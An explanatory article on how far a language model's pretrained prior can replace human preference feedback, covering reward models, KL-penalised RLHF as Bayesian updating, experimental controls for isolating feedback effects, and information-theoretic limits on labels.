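# How Much Do Pretrained Priors Substitute for Human Feedback?

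## What are a pretrained prior and a feedback signal?

Learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person looks at two answers from a chatbot, or two short videos of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. After enough of these choices, the system produces more of what people pick. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot specify as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear what function of the robot's sensor readings would reward doing this properly.

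Early systems of this kind began with no knowledge of the task. Many current ones begin with a language model, a neural network already trained on a huge amount of text, which gives it a lot of information about what a polite email or a working program looks like. The pretrained prior and the feedback signal can then both contribute to a good result. The pretrained prior is the information and tendencies a model has for a task before it receives any feedback on it. The feedback signal is information about how good particular outputs are, given as comparisons, scores, edits or comments.

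In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a belief that someone holds before seeing the data. Here the term covers a model's habits as well as its knowledge, since a model may be able to summarise an article and still tend to continue it instead. Feedback contains a judgement of the model's own output. This excludes task descriptions, which state what people want, and demonstrations, which show someone doing the task well.

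### Learning from comparisons alone

Christiano's team trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each agent's policy, the network that chooses its actions, started with random weights. Three processes then ran at the same time. As the agent acted, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to increase the predicted reward. A person was shown pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. A second network trained on the choices collected so far and supplied the predicted reward. A network trained on preference labels to score outputs is called a reward model.

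Christiano and colleagues tried to leave the agent no source for its goal other than human feedback. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because the agent could have inferred its reward from it. In some of the robotics tasks, an episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so they removed those endings too. After these changes, they wrote of the agent, "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do." A learner that starts with no knowledge of the task and must get all of it from feedback is a tabula rasa learner.

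The person supplies choices, but the policy needs numbers. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every output a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

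*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests an apology and a new deadline, and the other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. If a reward model scores the polite reply at 2.0 and the curt one at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The formula then gives $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that the polite reply will win about 82% of comparisons. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, and equal scores would give 50%.

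Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation, starting from the choices and looking for scores that make them likely. Training does this by minimising the average of $-\log P$ for the chosen option across all comparisons. If the person picks the polite reply, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the person picks the curt one, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the score difference about four and a half times as hard in the opposite direction. People sometimes choose oddly or by mistake, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

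The method needed few labels. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, agents learned substantially in most games from 5,500 comparisons, though the Q*bert agent never learned to beat the first level. The team also taught a simulated hopping robot to do repeated backflips without a reward formula, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

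In these experiments, it is fairly easy to separate the effect of feedback from that of prior knowledge, because only the people knew anything about the goal. The contractors were given written instructions for every task. For the four-legged "Ant" robot, they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels then worked significantly better than simulated labels computed from the true reward. The drawback of starting with no prior knowledge is that learning takes many labels. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) cite a benchmark in which a task as simple as pressing a button takes more than 10,000 comparisons, which they attribute to preference learning being "often tabula rasa".

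### Starting from a model that already knows something

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the blank start with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. GPT-2 is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text and has had no instruction or preference training. Most of the prior comes from this text-prediction stage, which has grown a great deal since. Zeng and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words.

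One copy of the pretrained network became the policy. Another copy, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, became the reward model, on the grounds that a reward model for text has to understand language. Lambert describes the same construction as standard practice today. The prior therefore shapes both what the system writes and how it generalises from human labels.

Ziegler and colleagues used human comparisons to train a model on two style tasks, continuing a story cheerfully and continuing it with vivid physical description. People preferred the output of the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the same model's output before feedback 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the labels to 20,000 made almost no difference, since the model with fewer labels still won 48% and 47% of the direct comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style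 may need little data because earlier work had shown text-trained models learning to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Summarising was harder, and even with 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked this, possibly because some used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The labels were also noisy. When the researchers chose the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

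A detail of the method makes the division of labour explicit. The labellers judged only style. To keep the text coherent and on topic, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever the new policy $\pi$ moved away from the original model $\rho$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this quantity on average has a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues derive:

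$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal result is the prior multiplied by a factor that depends on the feedback. If the two replies about the late assignment, whose scores differ by 1.5, are the only possible replies and $\beta = 1$, the feedback multiplies the odds of the polite reply by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. A model that was originally polite 50% of the time becomes polite 82% of the time, while one that was originally polite 10% of the time becomes polite 33% of the time with the same feedback. If the original model gives a reply zero probability, no finite score can make the new model produce it. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula is a good first explanation of why we can't tell how much the labels contributed by looking only at the finished model.

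This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and assistants such as ChatGPT grew out of it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. First, hired labellers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the labellers ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, with no new human labels, to push the imitation-trained model's answers towards higher scores from the reward model. Recipes have grown since then. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and a well-documented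 open recipe called Tülu 3 starts with about a million mostly machine-written examples.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes InstructGPT's capabilities mainly to the pretrained prior. It says the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is plausible for skills such as translation or arithmetic. It is a weaker argument about behaviour, which a little training can change a lot. For example, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

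A language model can also apply its prior to robot training by writing reward code, which is a reward function in the form of a program. For example, the program might add points for forward speed and subtract them for wobbling. In ICPL, a system by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes six such programs. Each program is used to train a robot. A person watches videos of the six results and picks the best and the worst, and these choices go into GPT-4's prompt for the next round. Reward code therefore contains a version of the goal before anyone has given feedback, whereas a reward model learns the goal from labels.

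### Two explanations for one result

Prior and feedback can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of system.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained prior | An untrained agent | The robots and Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues |
| Pretrained prior | A base model with a good prompt | InstructGPT, ICPL |

Papers often compare a system that has both a language model and feedback with one that has neither, which doesn't show how much each contributed. Imagine a robot that scores 10 points untrained and 70 after a language model has written its reward and a person has guided the revisions. The published gain is 60 points. If the language model's first attempt would have scored 60 without help, the person added 10 of those points. If it would have scored 15, the person added 55.

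Comparing a system with one that uses only feedback also doesn't show how much the first system's feedback contributed. ICPL beat older preference learners on the harder tasks with 49 comparisons to their 15,000, but those learners had no language model, so GPT-4's prior could explain the entire gap. Yu and colleagues raised this problem about their own system, asking, "Is the LLM actually performing preference learning?" They thought GPT-4 might instead have seen the tasks in its training data and been able to write the right reward immediately.

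InstructGPT's measured gain depends on the baseline. Labellers preferred its largest version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 prompted with a few examples of good behaviour only 71% of the time. A better prompt therefore gave the base model some of the apparent benefit of training, and the remaining gain combines the effects of the demonstrations and the rankings.

Systems of the same type can differ in how much they rely on feedback. Among language models that choose scientific experiments, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) reports that the models were insensitive to the experimental results, whereas *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that newer models did worse when the researchers withheld the results.

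Cost is one reason to ask how far a pretrained prior can replace human feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put the labour for 5,000 Atari labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage, and computing at $25. Lambert now gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract for preference data, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars go on labels that never reach a final model. Expert judgement costs even more. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to a report in The Information that 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Only part of that money buys preference labels, since Mercor also sells other training data and evaluations.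 But a lab that knew where its model's prior was already good enough could stop paying for judgements there and spend the money where the model guesses wrong. Many teams already replace human labels with AI feedback, which means preference labels or scores from a model. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI feedback went into the latest models.

The other reason is control. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Even this narrow claim assumes that the labellers changed the model's behaviour. If they approve of what the model would have written anyway, they have not steered it, yet the finished model looks the same as one that followed them. Testing whether people control the result requires cases where they want something the model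 would not have guessed.

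## Which comparisons separate the prior from the feedback?

A researcher who builds all four kinds of system for one task, and scores them in the same way, has a two-by-two design. Suppose the scores come out like this:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained prior | 0 | 5 |
| Pretrained prior | 60 | 75 |

The feedback effect is performance with feedback minus performance without it, for the same model, prompt and budget. Here it is 15 points for the system with a prior and 5 points for the system without one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 points. It is positive, so feedback helps more when the system has a prior. If the system with both prior and feedback had scored only 62, feedback would have added 2 points with the prior and 5 without it, for an interaction of −3. A negative interaction means that the prior and the feedback partly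 substitute for each other.

When the prior and feedback interact, the credit each gets for the 75 points depends on which is counted first. If the prior comes first, it gets 60 points and feedback gets the remaining 15. If feedback comes first, it gets 5 points and the prior gets 70. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the two orders, giving 65 points to the prior and 10 to feedback. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a lab that already has the language model and is deciding whether to buy labels should use the 15 points, which is the gain from adding feedback to the prior.

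The feedback-only condition is the hardest to test, because removing the prior usually means switching to a different learner. Yu and colleagues used older preference-learning algorithms for this condition. On the simulated Ant robot, with the same 49 simulated comparisons, PrefPPO scored 0.74 and PEBBLE scored 5.99. The measured interaction between prior and feedback therefore depends on which algorithm represents "no prior". Comparing only the two systems with a prior, one with feedback and one without, avoids this problem and is enough to measure the effect of feedback on that model.

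### Giving the baseline as many attempts

The easiest way to estimate the prior-only score is a zero-shot baseline, which is the same model's score on the task with no examples and no feedback. However, the baseline and the trained model are often tested under different conditions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models with standard evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were significantly too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when evaluated correctly. Likely causes include the answer format, the code that extracts answers, the sampling temperature and the limit on output length. If training mainly teaches a model to put its answer in the required place, a bad baseline makes this look like better reasoning. A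 "zero-shot" assistant may also have learned from a lot of human feedback before the experiment began.

Even a well-run zero-shot baseline usually gets one attempt, while a system with feedback may get dozens. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, the probability of at least one success in $n = 30$ attempts is $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$. A system that learns nothing can therefore appear to improve from 10% to 96% if something picks out the successful attempt.

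The formula cannot replace running the 30 attempts, because an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 10%, but 30 attempts solve only about half the tasks.

GPT-4 writes 30 reward programs in one run of ICPL, the system by Yu and colleagues. They report the best of five runs, which together produce 150 programs. If each program had a 2% chance of being excellent, one run would have a 45% chance of producing an excellent program, and five runs would have a 95% chance. They treat every method this way, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the scores describe a lucky run more than a typical one.

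The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether feedback helps. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) let small code-writing models retry failed programs up to eight times. The feedback came from automatic tests, but the same problem applies to feedback from people. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt and 68.8% after retries whose prompts included its failed program and the test output, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. When Verma retried with only the original prompt, the model solved 74.9%. Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Across the models tested, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the prompt included the failed program, compared with 2–14% when it did not.

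The open-loop ablation tests a whole system by giving it the same number of attempts but removing the feedback to the generator. Other budgets may still differ, since a system that revises its reward also trains trial robots along the way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The original revision procedure scored 525, and ordinary training on the standard reward scored 453. But ordinary training scored 882 when it got the same total number of episodes as the revision procedure.

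### Selecting outputs and changing them

An open-loop run often still needs feedback to choose which output to keep. In ICPL's open-loop runs, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward programs without feedback on any of them, and the best one was then selected by its true task score. In a separate test, which aimed to make a simulated humanoid jump like a person, a volunteer picked the best open-loop video.

Feedback can therefore select among outputs the model already produces, or change which outputs it produces. Suppose the 60 points in the example above came from picking the best of 30 open-loop attempts, and an average attempt scores 40. Then selection adds 20 points and changing the generation adds another 15, for a full feedback effect of 35 points. An experimenter who calls the 60 "prior only" will miss the 20 points from selection, which are more than half of that effect.

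Feedback that only selects among a model's outputs works well if one in every ten or twenty is good. If only one in a million is good, choosing among 30 is almost useless, but a comment on what went wrong might make good outputs common.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple sampling methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs using their scores, on nine mathematical optimisation problems. The simplest method sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other put a random subset of earlier programs that had run without errors into the prompt for the next batch, so the model could build on them without knowing which had scored well. With $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that showed earlier programs did so on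 six. However, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the same simple methods did worse than evolution systems on the three domains it examined, so an open-loop ablation has to be run for each kind of task.

Selecting by a noisy score also tends to overstate how good the winner is. If 30 programs are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the best measured score will be about two standard deviations above the true average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in the automated design of scaffolds, which are sequences of language-model calls that solve a problem together. Search methods that evaluated each scaffold only three times picked scaffolds whose accuracy dropped below that of a simple majority vote on new questions. The remedy is to score the winner again on fresh data.

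### Keeping the form of feedback and removing its information

Deleting feedback from a prompt also shortens the prompt and removes the model's earlier attempts. These changes can themselves affect the result, so several researchers have used placebo feedback. Verma's placebo contained the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, with no details. Seeing the failed attempt lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.8% with plain resampling to 70.9% with the placebo. Adding the real test output raised the rate to 73.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

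İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment and did find value in the content. It covered 290 combinations of model and problem in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Models solved 15 more of these cases when shown failed code with facts from its execution than when shown the same kind of code with generic bullet points. But the advantage reversed in a small separate sample, and showing code with facts solved no more cases than plain resampling (26 each). The two papers report different results on whether the content beats a placebo, but neither shows it beating a fresh attempt in models this small.

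A shuffled-feedback control attaches real feedback to the wrong outputs. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* pairs each gene or molecule with the measured result of a different one. The prompt keeps the same candidates and spread of results but loses the link between them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) combines this control with plain resampling. Its placebo has the same template, number of rounds and length of history as the real feedback, but the contents are randomly reassigned.

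Comparing true feedback with shuffled feedback can understate or overstate the value of the true feedback. It can understate it because shuffling leaves some information in place. A long list of low scores still suggests that most attempts failed and that something different is worth trying. In a short history, shuffling may even leave the right answer in place. If one of six outputs is labeled "best", a random reassignment returns the label to the same output one time in six. The comparison can overstate the value of true feedback because wrong feedback can do harm. Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, had GPT-4 revise guesses about which messages were lies in the board game Diplomacy. It did about as well as the initial guesses when the words "No feedback." replaced the advice, but worse when the advice had been written for other conversations.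 Suppose a system scores 75 with true feedback, 60 with none and 50 with shuffled feedback. The gap between true and shuffled feedback is 25 points, but 10 of those points come from the harm done by the wrong feedback.

A careless shuffle can also change the order of the records. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) separately test moving scores to different actions and moving intact pairs of action and score to new positions. They trained five pairs of small learners that made identical choices on the original histories. After reordering the records, they found that one learner in each pair never changed its choice, while the other changed 54–80% of its choices. So two systems with equal final scores can use the same feedback very differently. Language models can also give different answers when given the same prompt twice, so Xu and colleagues subtract this background variation.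 If a model's answers differ 20% of the time without shuffling and 25% of the time with it, the shuffle accounts for only 5 percentage points.

Flipping preferences reverses the information instead of destroying it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on earlier pairs of answers, keeps the answers the same, and counts how often the model reverses its prediction for a new pair. The test includes only cases where the original prediction was correct and the swap clearly implies the opposite preference. A model that relies entirely on its prior will not change its prediction. A high flip rate shows that the labels influence the model, but not that they improved its accuracy, because the model might have made the same correct prediction without them.

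When feedback changes a model's weights, the closest equivalent is a random-reward control, which assigns rewards by chance but keeps the same prompts, algorithm and number of updates. If performance still rises, as it has for some models, information in the reward cannot be the cause. But random rewards can also strengthen the prior. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a model on a choice between two equally good actions using GRPO, an algorithm widely used for language models. The model drifted towards whichever action it had favoured at the start, which did not happen with a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE. An experiment therefore needs the model before this training as a second baseline. The starting model matters too. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links conflicting conclusions about such training, including the claim that rewards need not be very accurate, to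 how well the model already fits the task.

### Goals that the model would not guess

A counter-prior test uses a task whose correct goal the model would not guess. For example, a person might secretly prefer summaries that leave out the main conclusion. If the system learns to write such summaries, the information must have come from the person.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests worked examples instead of feedback, using some images that agree with what a model has learned to expect and others that contradict it. If examples only taught the answer format, they should help equally on both. For a model with 235 billion parameters, 16 examples raised accuracy by 27.2% on the contradictory images and by 2.9% on the ordinary ones. For a model with 32 billion, accuracy rose by 15.1% on the contradictory images and fell by 1.6% on the ordinary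 ones. The smallest models gained less, and their gains were more even across the two kinds of image, which suggests that they mainly learned the format.

A counter-prior test can show that people are able to steer a system. But because its goals are deliberately unusual, the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much feedback adds on everyday tasks, where the prior is often right.

A curve of performance against the number of labels covers the everyday case better. Its height at zero labels shows what the prior achieves, its rise shows what the labels add, and the horizontal distance between the curves with and without a prior shows how many labels the prior saves. A flat curve, though, can mean either that a few labels were enough or that the method could not use them. Ziegler and colleagues found almost no difference between 5,000 and 20,000 labels on their style tasks, apparently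 because 5,000 were enough. Yu and colleagues found that PEBBLE scored 0.26 with 49 comparisons and 0.25 with 15,000 on a task with a simulated robot hand. ICPL scored 13.2 on the same task, so PEBBLE's curve was flat because it could not use the labels. On a cabinet-opening task, the same increase in labels raised PEBBLE's score from 0.05 to 0.86.

### Prompts, noise and ceilings

A system with feedback often also has a better prompt. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing circles into a square. It found the best previously reported result in all three runs with the default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A researcher who gives such hints only to the new system will credit their effect to the method. Wang and colleagues avoid this in one experiment by giving the versions with and without revision the same instructions,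 first reward program and random seed.

Results can vary widely between seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. In a grid world where an agent has to find a key and open a door, reward programs that Wang and colleagues obtained in one attempt led to 58.3% success on average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points across ten runs. Most runs either succeeded or failed almost completely. With ten runs per condition, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 21 points. Reliably detecting a true effect of 15 points would take roughly 150 independent runs per condition. Those runs need to include new reward programs from the language model, because retraining an agent on the same program misses most of the variation. On this task, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the researchers kept one program and changed the training seed, and 47.5 when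 they changed the program.

Ceilings hide feedback effects too. On ICPL's two easiest tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, every method scored 499. One of Wang and colleagues' grid worlds had the opposite problem, as no method succeeded more than 0.8% of the time. A ceiling can also create a false interaction. If the maximum score in the opening example had been 62, the combined system would have scored 62 instead of 75, and prior and feedback would have looked like substitutes.

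Models often start with high scores because the benchmark appeared in their pretraining data. Memorised solutions are part of the prior, but they only help on published tasks, so results on these benchmarks underestimate what feedback would add on a new task. Gideoni and colleagues partly address this by using models whose training data ended months before the record solutions they were trying to match were published. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their language models had seen the grid worlds before. An open-loop ablation helps because a memorised solution should appear without feedback, but it cannot show how the system would do on an unpublished task.

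### When the comparison finds no difference

A null result is weak evidence that feedback is useless. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, revising the reward raised success by 15.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −25.1 to 51.9. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes both a large benefit and serious harm. İşcan likewise notes that the tie at 26 solved cases is not evidence that the two methods are equivalent. To show that an effect is small, an experiment needs a narrow interval. Verma tested a different intervention, adding solutions to other problems to the prompt, and got an interval narrow enough to rule out effects larger than about 3.5 points in either direction.

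The measure can also miss a real improvement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares revisions that a model wrote with and without access to user feedback. Revisions with feedback fixed the targeted problems significantly more often. Yet when a fix was possible only because of the feedback, language model judges frequently preferred the revision written without feedback. A researcher who relied on those judges could conclude that feedback has no effect. When people supply the feedback, it is safer to have the same people judge the revisions, or to check directly for the change they requested.

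| Control | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot baseline | How well does the model do unaided? | Often has fewer attempts and a worse prompt |
| Open-loop ablation | Does feedback improve what the model generates? | The best attempt is usually picked using feedback |
| Shuffled feedback | Does it matter which output the feedback belongs to? | Wrong feedback can do harm |
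| Flipped preferences | Does the model follow the labels? | Influence is not the same as benefit |
| Random reward | Does training help without information in the reward? | The algorithm may strengthen the prior |
| Counter-prior test | Can people steer the model away from its guess? | Unusual goals exaggerate the everyday effect |
| Curve against number of labels | How much does each extra label add? | A flat curve has several explanations |

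## How much feedback can a good prior save in theory?

Two theoretical calculations give rough limits on how much feedback a prior can save, assuming ideal training. The first shows how strongly feedback has to favour an answer that the starting model rarely gives. The second shows how many yes-or-no judgements a learner needs to find out what people want.

### Training as a Bayesian update

When RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is the starting model's distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

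For a single prompt, let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability under the new model. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

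$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is now the prior times a factor for the reward. These products don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, $Z$, to get a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Writing the denominator as $Z\pi^*(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

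The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies a prior by the probability of the evidence and divides by a total. Korbak and colleagues make the match exact, for $\beta = 1$ and rewards of zero or less, by treating $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that an output is acceptable. Suppose a model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and that reply A has a 10% chance of being acceptable and reply B a 90% chance. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.09 for both replies, so after the update each has a probability of one half.

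A smaller penalty strength $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. Halving it to 0.5 squares the two chances, as if two independent judges had each found the reply acceptable. This raises reply B to 90%. With no penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, however unlikely it was under the prior.

### Overturning the starting model's preference

Taking the ratio of two outputs removes $Z$ and shows what it takes to change the model's mind:

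$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

If only two answers are possible, the rarer one needs the following advantage in reward:

| Prior probability of the answer | Advantage to draw level | Advantage to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2β |
| 0.1 | 2.2β | 4.4β |
| 0.001 | 6.9β | 9.1β |
| 0.000001 | 13.8β | 16.0β |
| 0 | impossible | impossible |

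In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) work through the case where the prior probability is 0.1. Each further tenfold drop in that probability adds only about 2.3β to the required advantage, so even very unlikely answers may still be learnable.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts these advantages into rates of human preference. With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 2.2 means that people prefer the rarer answer 90% of the time, and 6.9 means 99.9%. People therefore have to prefer the rarer answer as often as the model originally produced its rival. With $\beta = 0.1$, the answer with prior probability 0.001 needs an advantage of only 0.69, which means people prefer it two-thirds of the time. But a small $\beta$ also magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by one point, $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies that answer's odds by about 22,000.

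An answer with zero prior probability stays at zero, because moving any probability to it would make the penalty infinite. But language models almost never assign an exact zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the network's final step gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some probability, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The practical limit comes from sampling, because training cannot reward an answer that the model never produces. If a correct answer has a one-in-a-billion chance on each attempt, a million attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

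### Finding out what people want

The calculation so far assumes the reward is known, but the learner has to infer it from people's choices. The relevant prior here is over the goals people might have. There are $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ yes-or-no answers, so $n$ answers carry at most $n$ bits and can distinguish at most $2^n$ goals. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely goals takes at least 10 answers, and exactly 10 if each question rules out half of the remaining goals.

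If some goals are more likely than others, the best questions halve the remaining probability rather than the number of remaining goals. Identifying a goal with prior probability $p$ then takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ answers, which is about 1 when $p = 1/2$ and about 20 when $p = 2^{-20}$ (roughly one in a million).

A prior can only make some goals cheaper by making others more expensive, because its probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose there are 1,024 goals and the prior has one favourite, with the rest of its probability spread evenly over the others:

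| Prior's confidence in its favourite | Answers if it is right | Answers if it is wrong | Average if it is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No favourite | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 99.9% | about 0 | about 20 | about 10 |

A prior with 50% confidence saves 9 answers when it is right and requires only 1 extra when it is wrong. At 99.9% confidence, a wrong prior doubles the number of answers needed, and a prior that is right only half the time saves nothing on average. The savings therefore depend on how often the prior is right and whether its confidence matches that rate.

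These figures assume that every answer is correct. If people give the wrong answer a fraction $e$ of the time, each answer carries at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. At an error rate of 20%, this is about 0.28 bits, so getting 10 bits takes about 36 answers. That is a realistic amount of noise. Korbak and colleagues cite a summarisation study in which labellers agreed with each other 68% of the time, which is what we would expect from two people who each make independent mistakes 20% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). Some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste, which more labels would not remove.

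Real learners need many more labels than this minimum, partly because good questions may not exist. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons (2011)* studies how to rank objects by comparing two at a time, when the objects are points in space ranked by their distance from an unknown point. In two dimensions, the counting argument gives a minimum of roughly 40 comparisons for 1,000 objects, but some arrangements may need at least 999. A tabula rasa learner also considers a vast number of goals that no person would have, so it probably needs more labels.

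The starting model also affects how much information each judgement provides. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters (2026)* notes that when a reward only marks answers right or wrong, $k$ attempts at a prompt provide at most $k$ bits. They reach that limit only if the model succeeds half the time. An attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average at a 1% success rate, and none if the model always fails.

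*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency (2026)* describes a common argument that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the base model already has. Pretraining gets a signal from every token, whereas reinforcement learning may get a single number for an answer hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The argument gives good reason to expect short training runs to rely heavily on the prior, because twenty bits are enough to select one of a million behaviours the model already has but too few to specify a complicated new one. The argument is weaker for long runs, which can collect millions of judgements.

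### The prior inside the reward model

The pretrained prior affects RLHF through both the policy and the reward model, since the reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained model too. The evidence in the Bayesian update is therefore not independent of the prior. Suppose people's choices justify a reward advantage of 2.2 for an answer that the policy gives 10% of the time, but the reward model's pretrained leanings halve this to 1.1. With $\beta = 1$, the answer ends up at 25% instead of 50%. Reward models keep some of these leanings after training. If the policy and the reward model share a mistake, human labels have to correct the reward model before its scores can correct the policy.

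### Where real training departs from the formula

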